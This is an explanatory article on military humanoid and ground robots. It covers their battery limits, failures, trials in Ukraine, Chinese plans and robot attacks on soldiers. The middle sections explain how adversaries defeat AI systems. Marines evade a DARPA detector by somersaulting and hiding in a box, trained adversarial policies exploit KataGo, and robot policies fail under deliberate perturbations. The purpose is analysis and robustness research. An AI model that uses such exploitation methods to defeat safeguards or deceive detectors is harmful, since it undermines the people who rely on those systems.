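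One collapse doesn't show how often Alex falls. In May it had walked over gravel, a slippery surface and uneven pavement without a power cable or a safety line, according to Centrum.cz's *Armáda USA vybrala humanoida Alex pro místa, kde vojákům hrozí smrt* ("The US Army has chosen the humanoid Alex for places where soldiers risk death"). The bucket is stronger evidence, because digging is one of the jobs on Irwin-Clark's list and a recruit can fill a bucket without being taught.

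Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, told Military Times that each of the Army's requirements was "beyond what is possible given the current state of the art". He said no robot can run at 28 miles an hour while carrying 50 pounds and operating for 24 hours. His team had aimed only for its robot Alex to turn up, move around unsupported at a reasonable pace and respond to commands.

Griffin had a reason to stress how hard the test was, because his robot had just left on a gurney. His example is also beyond any soldier. Bolt averaged about 23 miles an hour in his record race, but he carried no load and ran for less than ten seconds. A robot that falls short of that standard could still match an infantryman, who walks far more than he sprints. The useful parts of the example are the 50-pound (23-kilogram) load and the 24-hour duration, since many soldiers could carry that weight on and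 off for a day.

### Two hours on a battery

Humanoids come much closer to matching the weight than the 24 hours. The figures below are the makers' own. Those for Alex and Figure 03 come from Centrum.cz, those for Atlas from Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), and those for the last robot from Humanoid's *Alpha Bipedal*. The makers may have measured them differently.

| Robot | Weight | Load | Battery life |
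|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 85 kg | over 15 kg | over 2 hours |
| Atlas | 90 kg | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg briefly | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |
| Figure 03 | 61 kg | 20 kg | 5 hours |
| Alpha Bipedal | 90 kg | 15 kg | 4 hours |

Atlas could carry Griffin's 23 kilograms, though perhaps for only two hours. IHMC does not specify whether Alex's two hours are spent walking, lifting or mostly standing still.

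A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A robot's endurance t is the energy in its battery, E, divided by the power it draws, P:

t = E/P

The Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid weighing about 47 kilograms, has a battery that holds 0.864 kilowatt-hours and lasts between 1.5 and 2 hours, according to the robot directory Humanoid Hub's *Unitree H1*. It must therefore draw about 500 watts on average. If the draw grows in proportion to weight, a robot as heavy as Alex needs about 900 watts. NASA's *R5 Fact Sheet* (2023) gives the battery of Valkyrie, an older and much heavier humanoid, as 1.8 kilowatt-hours. With a battery that size, the 85-kilogram robot would last

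1.8 kWh / 0.9 kW = 2 hours

If the robot kept moving throughout a 24-hour patrol with soldiers, it would need about 21.6 kilowatt-hours, or twelve of these batteries. Lithium battery packs store roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so the twelve would weigh about 108 kilograms, more than the robot. A soldier working hard might burn 4,500 kilocalories in a day, or about 5 kilowatt-hours. About two kilograms of packed rations supply that, and he can keep going for a while if they run out.

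Nobody walks for 24 hours without a break, so a fairer test would have the robot walk for six hours and sit with its motors off for the rest of the time. It would need three batteries, one inside it and two spare. The spares weigh about 18 kilograms, which is roughly all Alex can carry and leaves nothing for water or ammunition. Atlas could carry them and another 12 kilograms.

Limited battery life is almost no problem in a factory, where Atlas can walk to a charging station and change its own battery in three minutes. An empty battery recharges in an hour and a half. On a front line, somebody would have to bring the charging station forward, supply it with power and hide it.

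Hydroplane, one of the Army's winners, proposes a hydrogen fuel cell instead. Its founder, Anita Sengupta, told Military Times that the company shrank a 10-kilowatt system built for the Marines because a humanoid needs only "a few kilowatts". Her figure is higher than the 900 watts above, probably because a power source has to cover peak demand, such as when the robot climbs or recovers from a stumble. A robot drawing a constant 2 kilowatts would empty the 1.8-kilowatt-hour battery in 54 minutes. Hydroplane has not yet run a humanoid on its fuel cell. Kent reports that the military group behind the contest is turning to power and energy next.

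Four-legged robots also have limited endurance. ZDNet Korea reports that a 70-kilogram Chinese military robot dog lasts about two and a half hours, or 10 kilometers, with a load of up to 20 kilograms.

### Falls, heat, water and dirt

Training has made humanoids much better at staying upright, but a robot that falls must also survive the landing and get up. A soldier who trips on the stairs usually gets up within seconds. An 85-kilogram robot that can't get up blocks the stairs, and its side must either leave it or send people to drag it out. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds that the enemy could get any data stored on a captured humanoid.

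A humanoid's many moving parts make breakdowns more likely. Phantom MK-1, an American military humanoid, has about 20 motors. If each motor has a 99% chance of lasting through a mission, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 last is about 82%. For a tracked vehicle with two equally reliable drive motors, it is about 98%. A humanoid can manage without some of its motors, such as one in a wrist, but losing one in a knee or an ankle would probably make it fall.

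Heat limits how hard the motors can work. The force a motor exerts is roughly proportional to the electric current I, while the heat it produces is

I²R

where R is the resistance of its windings. Doubling the load on a knee therefore quadruples the heat in its motor. The robot heats up even when it holds a crouch without moving, unless its designers fit a brake or a lock. This helps explain why heavy lifting halves Atlas's battery life. The weather adds to the difficulty. Boston Dynamics rates Atlas for temperatures from −20 to 40 °C, and a robot that is hot from its own work has less margin on a summer afternoon.

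Water and dirt look easier to overcome. Phantom MK-1 is not waterproof, which would rule it out of most trenches for much of the year. But Atlas is rated IP67, which means it keeps out dust and can survive half an hour under a meter of water. Boston Dynamics achieved that in a robot meant for factories, so a military manufacturer should be able to do the same. Seals would keep mud out of the joints, but the robot's feet could still get stuck in it.

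### What Phantom did in Ukraine

The company Foundation designed its humanoid robot, Phantom, for military work. The Phantom MK-1 is about 175 centimeters tall and weighs about 80 kilograms, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*. Two of them went to Ukraine in February 2026.

Accounts of what the robots did in Ukraine vary. Levytska (2026), drawing on a Time magazine article, writes in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* that their first purpose was to support reconnaissance at the front. Militarnyi, summarizing a later CNBC report, says they mostly did logistics in dangerous areas. Dnevnik.hr's *Ukrajina želi ratne humanoidne robote na prvoj crti bojišta* ("Ukraine wants humanoid war robots on the front line"), which draws on Business Insider, describes a closed demonstration at an undisclosed location, where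 the robots picked up supplies. Foundation's managers called the demonstration preparation for later military use and said that humanoids were not ready for front-line combat.

The trials tested delivery work, so they provide no evidence about fighting. According to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, thinks they proved that the MK-1 can make supply pickups that now endanger soldiers. But the MK-1 carries only about 20 kilograms, costs about $150,000 and has too little battery life for large-scale use.

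Foundation did learn from the trials what to fix. RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) ("Trials in Ukraine helped improve the Phantom MK2 robot") lists three needs: getting up unaided after a fall, stronger joints and a longer-lasting battery. The company presented the MK2 in November with protection against rain and dust and a stated load of 91 kilograms. That is more than four times the MK-1's load, whereas Pathak had earlier promised twice. If the robot can carry that much outdoors, it could carry a wounded man, which would be a real advance on anything in the table above.

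Foundation's production plans deserve more caution. Wu Minwen in China Youth Daily (2026) wrote in late October that the company intended to build 50,000 MK-1 robots by the end of 2027. Around the same time, according to RBC-Ukraine, Foundation ran short of cash and paid its staff late. It now plans to start early production of the MK2 at the beginning of 2027.

Foundation also sees an advantage in Phantom's heat signature, which co-founder Mike LeBlanc says in DefenseMirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* resembles a person's and could confuse the enemy. Wu agrees that the robot and a person are almost indistinguishable on an infrared screen. The resemblance may protect nearby soldiers by giving a drone pilot a false target, but it doesn't protect the robot, which the pilot will pursue as eagerly as he would a human soldier.

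### China's plans

China made about 95% of the humanoid robots shipped in 2025, and its military has begun to study what they could do in a war. In September 2026 Reuters published a review, carried by The Indian Express, of more than 100 procurement notices, patents, academic papers and other records. The most detailed plan came from researchers at a National University of Defense Technology test center, who modeled an attack on an enemy-held building in August 2025. In the model, six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles, joined two assault teams of soldiers and helped them clear the building room by room.

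The researchers assumed equipment they thought could be available within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. They did not specify the robots' weapons or how the robots would treat civilians. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, does not consider humanoids practical on a battlefield now but said that in five to ten years "they could very well be".

Even in this plan, the robots work with soldiers rather than replacing them. The purchases are modest. In May 2025 the military invited bids to supply one humanoid, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label movement and sensor data. Reuters found no evidence that China has given an armed humanoid to an operational unit. Wang Yonghua, of China's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that movement, perception and intelligence were unsolved problems, but that humanoids would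 "stream onto the battlefield" if engineers solved them and costs fell.

In early December 2026, Chinese state television showed a humanoid robot wearing a helmet and body armor, made by the state-owned arms company Norinco. Mint's *China unveiled humanoid robot soldier and wolves?* (2026) reports that it crawled under barbed wire and placed a dummy demolition charge. It also waved three four-legged "robot wolves" forward. In another demonstration, a humanoid copied the movements of a person in a motion-tracking suit, according to The Straits Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show*.

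Crawling is a good test because soldiers under fire do a lot of it, and a robot needs a different kind of control on its belly than on its feet. It is less clear how much the robot did by itself. A Norinco spokesman said its optical and radar sensors let it navigate autonomously. But the military commentator Song Zhongping, interviewed for Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration*, judged that it still needed a person to steer it past obstacles. He had only the video to go on, but he had little incentive to play down the robot to a state-owned newspaper that was celebrating it.

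A robot that copies an operator in a motion suit needs less skill of its own, but it still has to keep its balance, and its battery drains just as fast. Norinco sells such a system with another of its humanoids, Fuxi. Wu points out that an enemy can jam or break into the radio link such a robot relies on.

### Does a military robot need a human shape?

LeBlanc favors humanoids because, he told CBN, they could use the Humvees, rifles and heavy machine guns that armies already have. In July 2026, Ukraine's defense ministry and the state technology group Brave1 announced grants to develop Ukrainian humanoids, starting with simple ones, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces*.

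The argument for a humanoid is weakest for weapons and vehicles. A tracked robot can fire a machine gun with an electric signal, without a finger to pull the trigger. Engineers can also make a truck drive itself without putting a robot in the driver's seat. A humanoid makes more sense where an army owns thousands of old vehicles and converting them all would cost too much, or where one robot has to do many small jobs with different tools.

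The case for humanoids is stronger in buildings and other tight spaces, because stairs, ladders, hatches and narrow trenches suit a body with legs. Centrum.cz reports that the US Army wants humanoids mainly for towns, where obstacles often stop wheeled and tracked machines. LeBlanc thinks they could also take supplies into bunkers that drones can't reach. Juo-Min Chou, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that a single robot with two hands and two feet could in theory move, climb and handle objects inside buildings, tunnels and ships. A robot dog can also climb stairs, but without an arm it may be unable to open a closed door.

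For simpler scouting and supply work, Chou expects robots with wheels, tracks or four legs to be cheaper and easier to field in large numbers. Parakilas adds that power, communications and electronic warfare make sustained work at the front difficult for any ground robot. A humanoid has those problems and others that a tracked vehicle avoids. A tracked vehicle stays upright when its motors stop, so it can wait for hours with only its radio and camera running, and it can carry a battery too heavy for a humanoid.

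Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 66,300 supply and evacuation missions in the first half of 2026, according to the news agency UNIAN, while the only humanoid tested there was Phantom. This difference reflects which robots were available to buy as well as which work best. The price difference between humanoids and other ground robots may also shrink. UNIAN reports that the price of some civilian humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. Mass production could make humanoids cheap enough that an army could afford to lose them, but it would not extend their battery life.

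An army can use robots of different shapes. In the Norinco video, the humanoid works in spaces built for people, while robot wolves carry the weapons and squeeze through tight gaps. LeBlanc told CBN that the most enthusiasm so far has been for a job well away from the fighting, in which two humanoids would travel with a large drone and maintain it wherever it lands. They would use tools made for human hands and stand on firm ground, and they could recharge from the aircraft or the airfield.

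## What happens when the enemy does something the robot has never seen?

An airfield suits a robot partly because nobody there is trying to trick it. In close combat an enemy soldier will try, and skeptics expect the soldier to win by doing something the robot's training never included. A well-known American trial seems to support them.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The trial was part of Squad X, a DARPA program that gave infantry squads robots and sensors to scout for them. Its engineers were developing software to recognize people approaching a squad in a city, and they trained it for six days on a squad of Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, Phil Root of DARPA turned the test into a game that the Marines would win if any of them touched the robot before it detected them.

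The software detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, and two more hid under a cardboard box, where Root could hear them giggling. Futurism reports that another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it with only his smile showing. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarizes the story, which Paul Scharre tells in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. The article does not date the trial, but DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes experiments in 2018 and early 2019 with Root as program manager, so it probably took place around then.

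The game tested only perception. The robot did not shoot or defend itself, and a man can't shoot while doing somersaults. A human sentry would have noticed giggling from inside a box. The engineers had also trained the software on very little data, from one squad moving in one way. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023. The trial illustrates how a detector fails, but it is weak evidence of how often a modern one would.

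### Why an enemy is worse than bad luck

The software failed because of distribution shift: it had trained only on people walking, and the Marines approached in other ways. Suppose e(x) is the chance that a detector misses a person who approaches in way x, and p(x) is how common that approach is in the training data. If engineers test the detector on similar data, they will measure an average miss rate of

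Σ p(x)e(x)

In a new place, people approach differently, so p(x) changes to some other q(x), and the miss rate becomes

Σ q(x)e(x)

If people where the robot is deployed often crawl and the detector is bad at spotting crawlers, it will miss more people. Terrain and weather can raise q(x), the share of people using approach x, for a hard-to-detect approach only by chance, but an enemy does it deliberately. Once he knows which approach works best, he can use it every time. The overall miss rate then rises to the largest value of e(x), the miss rate for approach x, however rare that approach was in the tests.

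If a robot's detector misses ten of 1,000 possible ways of approaching the robot, it fails 1% of the time against someone who picks one at random, but every time against someone who knows one of the ten. Finding one of those ten by trial and error takes about 100 attempts on average, which would be suicidal against an armed robot but easy with a captured one. The Marines had a similar advantage if, as seems likely, they were the same men who had walked in front of the system all week.

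An enemy can't use every weakness he finds, because some approaches that fool a detector are too slow or leave him unable to fight. The defender can also add a different kind of sensor. A simple motion alarm would probably have detected the moving box, though stray dogs would also set it off.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) measured how much a determined attacker can gain in Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. They trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, another program that plays far better than any human. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it became good at exploiting KataGo without becoming good at Go, and it lost to human amateurs.

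The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, although KataGo was examining about 4,000 continuations before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best people. When KataGo examined ten million, which can take more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

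One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program without help from a computer.

The experiment gives the skeptics only weak evidence that a person could improvise a winning trick on the spot. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had found the weakness. Finding it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. A human could use the trick once a machine had discovered it, so the experiment does show the value of studying a copy of the enemy's machine beforehand.

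KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost nearly every game, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of its games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested three defenses, training new attackers against each. The table compares some of the results with the original ones.

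| Defense | Attacker's win rate | Continuations examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| None | 72% | 10 million |
| Practice on ring positions, up to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, up to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against newly trained attackers | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses helped, but none was enough. A defended program could usually beat the attackers it had trained against, and learning to beat them took little computing. In the nine-round defense, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But a new attacker still beat the finished program in 81% of games when the program examined 512 continuations per move, and in 4% when it examined 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Another attacker found an unrelated trick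 that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and it won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 continuations per move.

Tseng and colleagues point out that a person who understands the ring trick can easily explain to a novice how to stop it. KataGo saw many examples and still did not learn the general idea. They also consider Go a favorable case for the defender, since the rules are fixed and the attacker has a limited set of legal moves. A soldier has many more options than a Go player.

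In earlier research, attackers could also often beat simulated humanoids just by getting them to move slightly differently. Engineers have begun to train robots against such attackers. *Keep on Going* (2025) alternates between training a humanoid's movement policy and training an attacker to find the disturbances that policy handles worst. The method resembles the nine-round defense in Go, so a new attacker might get past it in the same way.

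### Robot arms in altered surroundings

Even when nobody is attacking, fairly small changes can make a robot fail. Many tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 10,000 altered versions of these tasks, for example with the light turned, the camera moved or the arm starting in a different position. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on them. The table compares π0 and π0.5, two forerunners of the π0.7 model that folded shirts.

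| What changed | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 97% |
| Lighting | 85% | 97% |
| Layout of the objects | 69% | 86% |
| Camera position | 14% | 71% |
| Arm's starting position | 6% | 75% |

The two models perform almost equally well when nothing changes, so most of the progress between them doesn't show up in the ordinary test. A buyer who saw only the top row would also miss most of the danger.

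Many of the older models had apparently memorized where things were. When Fei and colleagues told them to pick up a different object in the same scene, they almost always failed and tended to carry out the original task instead. More varied training partly fixed this. After one model was retrained on over 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, but with a new starting position it rose only from 22% to 30%.

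Newer models can still have serious weak spots. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one model's success rate dropped by less than two percentage points when the lighting changed, but it fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy failed every attempt at five tasks after two objects swapped places. The camera problem looks solvable, since *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) presents a model that works while a person carries the camera around. But an enemy needs to find only one weak spot that engineers have not yet fixed.

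Real robots have similar trouble. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 moved a cucumber successfully in nine of ten attempts, but in only seven under different lighting and four with a carrot next to the cucumber. Its successes at handing over a flower fell from nine to two when the background changed. Ten attempts are too few for precise figures, but the drops are large. In *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), the policies differed most in cluttered scenes, though these tables were less cluttered than a ruined house. The best policy completed 94 of 162 attempts in those scenes, while its two rivals completed 9 and 14.

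### Changes in the middle of a task

An enemy is more likely to change things while the robot is already moving. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested the effect of such changes in simulation by running each task with and without a sudden change, such as a moved block, a shifted camera or an obstacle. The changes lowered the success rates of ten policies by 4 to 10 percentage points each. Policies that completed the altered task were also 5 to 17 points less likely to complete the next one. A change in what the robot saw did less harm in the middle of a movement than at the start, apparently because the robot had already made progress.

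These losses are modest, but they are averages over changes that nobody chose to be harmful. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested policies from deliberately chosen awkward situations, most of them taken from attempts in which a robot had gone wrong. One policy that succeeded 98.8% of the time from a normal start succeeded only 48% of the time from these situations, and the best policy succeeded 64.4% of the time.

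In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm with and without interference. Without it, the arm completed at least 19 of 20 attempts at the tasks they checked. When they jolted the arm, rearranged the objects or gave it a new order halfway through, it completed at most 9 of 20. When the new order called for a different skill, such as pushing instead of picking up, it completed one of 20.

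They also built a remedy that brought the robot back to between 17 and 19 out of 20 without retraining it. Their software monitors activity inside the robot's network and raises an alarm when it no longer resembles the activity in successful runs. The software then goes back to the last moment when the activity looked normal and generates pictures of how the robot would have continued from there. The robot moves its arm, and any objects that matter, to match one of these pictures, and the original policy takes over again.

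Each round of planning took about 10 seconds, and the movement usually took about 9 more. That is fast enough for kitchen tasks but probably too slow for a gunfight. The more basic problem is that the method works by making the scene familiar again, for example by putting a cup back where it was, and a robot can't do that with an enemy who has just come through the wall.

### Walking on three legs

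Legged robots cope much better when the surprise affects their own bodies. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), the movement policy from earlier sections gets an additional input:

a = π(o, z)

Here z is an estimate of the robot's current condition, such as how far each joint can move and how much weight it is carrying. The robot works out z from its recent readings. If a leg moves less than commanded, for example, the joint may be stuck. In the tests, researchers suddenly reduced the range of one front leg's joints to 30%, or added a 5-kilogram load. The estimate settled within about 0.4 seconds, and the robot changed its gait. With the load, it lowered its body and kept its feet on the ground longer. A policy without such an estimate failed badly when the researchers tried similar changes on a real robot. The adaptive policy also sometimes failed in the most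 extreme conditions.

*LocoFormer* (2025) does not use a separate estimate. One policy controls many different robots and takes a long record of recent readings as input, so it can respond to what happened several seconds ago without changing its learned numbers. When a four-legged robot lost the use of one leg, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. When the researchers locked the wheels of another robot, it switched from rolling to walking. They also cut off a robot's lower legs, which they had never done in training. It stepped in place at first, but after tens of seconds it was walking on its knees.

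Other methods are slower and search for a new gait after the damage. One approach simulates a large library of gaits in advance, and the damaged robot tries the most promising. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) uses no library. The robot first finds a stable order for moving its remaining legs, then improves the movements over many variations, and can walk again in less than an hour. Researchers usually put the robot back on its feet between attempts. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026), the robot starts each attempt from wherever the last one left it, as it would have to on a battlefield.

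These results count against the claim that a machine can respond only to what its makers foresaw. A robot that starts walking on its knees without having practiced it is improvising. GEN-1 did something similar when it recovered a crooked washer. But physical movement provides unusually good feedback, because a robot can sense within a fraction of a second whether a step has worked. The software in the Squad X trial got no such feedback when a Marine hidden in a box crept past it.

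Training also affects how well a robot handles disturbances. *ExpertGen* (2026) pushed simulated robot hands at random while they worked. On one task, the success rate of a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations fell from about 82% to 2%. Policies that had learned by trial and error under such disturbances lost an average of 29 percentage points across three tasks. Engineers can prepare a robot for shoves in general without predicting each one, but it is harder to prepare one for deception in this way.

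### Who adapts faster?

The answer depends on whether there are seconds to react, minutes to change tactics during a fight, or days to retrain a whole fleet between fights.

In the first seconds after a surprise, robots are better than soldiers at adjusting their own movement. A soldier who loses the use of a leg is usually out of the fight, while a four-legged robot with the same injury may be walking again within seconds. But soldiers are better at recognizing what they see. Even a soldier who has never seen anyone somersault toward a guard post can tell at once that the moving figure is a person.

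People fall for other tricks. Armies use camouflage, decoys and ambushes because they work on soldiers. In 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to make German commanders expect the main invasion at Calais instead of in Normandy. Such tricks have to look convincing to people, but a trick that would not fool a child may still fool a machine. A robot and a soldier on watch together would therefore be harder to deceive than either alone, provided the soldier does not simply trust the robot.

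Over the next few minutes, soldiers have a clear advantage. If one of them sees a robot fail to detect a man in a box, he can radio the rest of his unit, and they will understand that a barrel might work as well. The robot's side has to notice that something is wrong before it can respond, and KataGo's high estimate of its chances just before it lost suggests that the robot's side may notice too late.

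Robots that use a general AI model as a planner could narrow the gap, because they can change their plans when warned in words. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems in simulated homes. In some tests a person interfered, for example by moving a coffee machine while the robot was pouring beans into it. The best system, which combined a planner with a learned policy, scored 51 out of 100 when people interfered or the lighting changed, but only 15 on open-ended jobs such as preparing for guests, where the robot had to work out what needed doing.

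Mao and colleagues also let the planners rewrite their own control software after each round of attempts. Over ten rounds, one system's score under such disturbances reached 47, compared with 27 without this ability. The system learned from experience without engineers, but each round consisted of 30 attempts at every task, and a robot in a firefight might get only one attempt.

Between fights, the advantage may shift to the robots. Once engineers have retrained one robot to recognize a man in a box, they can copy the new version to every other robot, including new ones from the factory. Soldiers have to teach each new recruit, and their experience is lost when they die. Suppose an army loses five robots a day to a new trick, and retraining takes ten days. It will lose 50 robots before the trick stops working, which may be acceptable if robots are cheap and the army has thousands of them.

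A drawback of the copying is that a trick that works on one robot works on every robot with the same software until the update arrives. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that different software might avoid many of the same failures. On one set of tasks, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the situations in which they had gone wrong, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same situations. Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose cases in which the first policy had failed. Still, an army with several kinds of software would be less likely to lose all its robots to one trick, though it would have more versions to maintain.

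One update does not end the contest, because the enemy can capture an updated robot and look for the next weakness, as the Go attackers did. In Ukraine, both sides keep changing their methods. Each army would then have a laboratory behind the front, one looking for tricks and the other for fixes, and both would probably use AI. A soldier who meets an unfamiliar robot alone has little time to find its weakness, so his chances are much better if somebody has already found it and told him.

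## What has happened when ground robots attacked soldiers in Ukraine?

In December 2024, Ukrainian ground robots attacked Russian soldiers near the village of Lyptsi, in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. The robots drove up to the soldiers' positions and exploded or opened fire. The soldiers knew aerial drones well, but nobody had prepared them for ground robots. According to the Ukrainians who planned the attack, the Russians shot back blindly with mortars and small arms and hit nothing.

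Ukrainian units have made many such attacks since. The robots have almost no embodied skill, so these attacks are the best available test of the last step in the skeptics' argument, that the side without such skill loses. Each robot carries a gun or explosives, and a person steers it by video. The robots can't climb a ladder, and deep mud can stop them.

### Lyptsi, December 2024

The first report of the Lyptsi attack came from a spokesperson for the brigade, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024*. The spokesperson did not give the date or identify the positions that the robots destroyed.

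Officers of the Khartiia Brigade gave a fuller account in the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). The attack involved about 30 ground and aerial drones, each with its own pilot. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including pilots, planners and support staff. The units rehearsed three times, partly because they feared that the Russians would spot the explosive-laden robots early and blow up the whole force. One officer who advised on the plan did not expect any success. The attack took an hour or two. Infantry moved in as soon as the ground robots finished, and Ukrainian troops still held the position the following February.

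A sergeant with the call sign Pan says in United24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault* that the Russians did not shoot down or destroy a single drone. The terrain caused more trouble, as one ground robot got stuck and another, armed with a machine gun, bogged down on its way back. The officers did not say how many Russians held the position, so it is hard to judge how difficult it was to take.

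### Two failed assaults and a cardboard sign

An attack in the summer of 2025, also in the Kharkiv region, is more informative because Ukrainian infantry had already stormed the same position twice and failed both times, losing men. The 3rd Assault Brigade then sent four remote-controlled vehicles, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. According to the brigade's account in The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*, the first vehicle blew up the entrance to the bunker, the second drove up to it and stopped, and the Russians left inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering. Deccan Herald describes a video of the surrender, in which two soldiers step out of the trench and walk to the Ukrainian lines.

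The ground robots had help from FPV drones, which also attacked the fortifications, according to the brigade's original post from July 2025, quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026). The two infantry assaults may also have worn the defenders down. Even so, this is the war's closest thing to a direct comparison between soldiers and robots, and the robots did better. The second vehicle only had to wait at the bunker's entrance, while a man with a rifle would have had to go in and fight at close range, where his skill would have mattered.

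Other units copied the method. By April 2026, NC13, a company of the 3rd Assault Brigade that specializes in armed ground robots, had carried out more than 100 attacks with them. For a full assault, it sent five or six explosive vehicles at once, along with robots carrying guns. A member of the company told AFP that Russian soldiers had repeatedly mistaken the machines for an infantry assault and abandoned their positions. He did not say how many attacks succeeded.

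In late February 2026, Russian soldiers were using a thick-walled school in the city of Kupiansk as an ammunition store and a base for drone pilots, with nets over every window to keep Ukrainian drones out. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the attack on the school, described it to reporters in an article carried by Deccan Herald. His robots set out at night in a snowstorm, which hid them from Russian drones. One fired rockets to drive the defenders away from the windows, and two others exploded in or beside the building. The stored ammunition went off, and the school collapsed on at least nine soldiers. One crawled out, and an aerial drone killed him.

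When infantrymen say that somebody has to go in, the job they cite most often is clearing a building like this. Kopach's robots destroyed the school instead of clearing it room by room as soldiers would have. An army can destroy a building only if it doesn't need it and believes there are no civilians inside.

### The machine guns of July 2026

Channel 24 describes a smaller attack in May 2026, in which Ukraine's 100th Mechanized Brigade used three robots. One distracted the Russians while another took 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter.

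In July, Ukraine's 33rd Assault Regiment attacked with robots carrying heavy machine guns, supported by FPV drones and by other drones that scouted and directed the fire. The commander of the regiment's drone battalion said the Russians were completely unprepared, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cited The Moscow Times. The commander said that in radio messages the Ukrainians intercepted, the Russians reported machine-gun fire without realizing it came from robots. The commander also said that an aerial drone hit one Russian who tried to shelter in a nearby building, and that all the ground robots returned to base.

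An aerial drone, not the machine guns, caused the only casualty in this account. The guns may still have helped by forcing the man to move, which is a large part of what infantry use machine guns for. Antena 3 also reports that Russia's defense ministry said Ukraine had used two machine-gun robots on the offensive in the Zaporizhzhia region. If the report is right, this is one of the few cases in which both sides acknowledge that the robots were there.

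### Operation Vivaldi

In September and October 2026, ground robots took part in a much larger battle north of Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Ukraine's Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, called the offensive Vivaldi and its four stages "seasons".

Heavy drones carried some of the robots over the front and dropped them behind the Russian lines. The corps called this a world first, according to Censor.NET's *For first time, Ukrainian forces have conducted ground assault behind enemy lines*. Other robots fired grenades at Russian positions, then drove in and exploded. The 3rd Assault Brigade also converted two old armored personnel carriers to run without crews, packed them with explosives and sent them against the strongest fortifications, according to Volny's *Staré sovětské BTR plné výbušnin a roboty v ruském týlu* ("Old Soviet BTRs full of explosives and robots in the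 Russian rear"). Robots also cleared mines. The corps says in Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles* that they cleared one very difficult stretch in two nights, which would have taken two companies of engineers a week.

The corps announced the end of the last stage on October 14 and said it had regained 277 square kilometers. Volny advises caution about this total. After the first stage, the corps had separately reported 10 square kilometers freed from occupation and 75 square kilometers cleared of Russian soldiers, who had been slipping through the Ukrainian lines in ones and twos. The later totals combine both kinds of territory, and all the figures come from the Ukrainian side.

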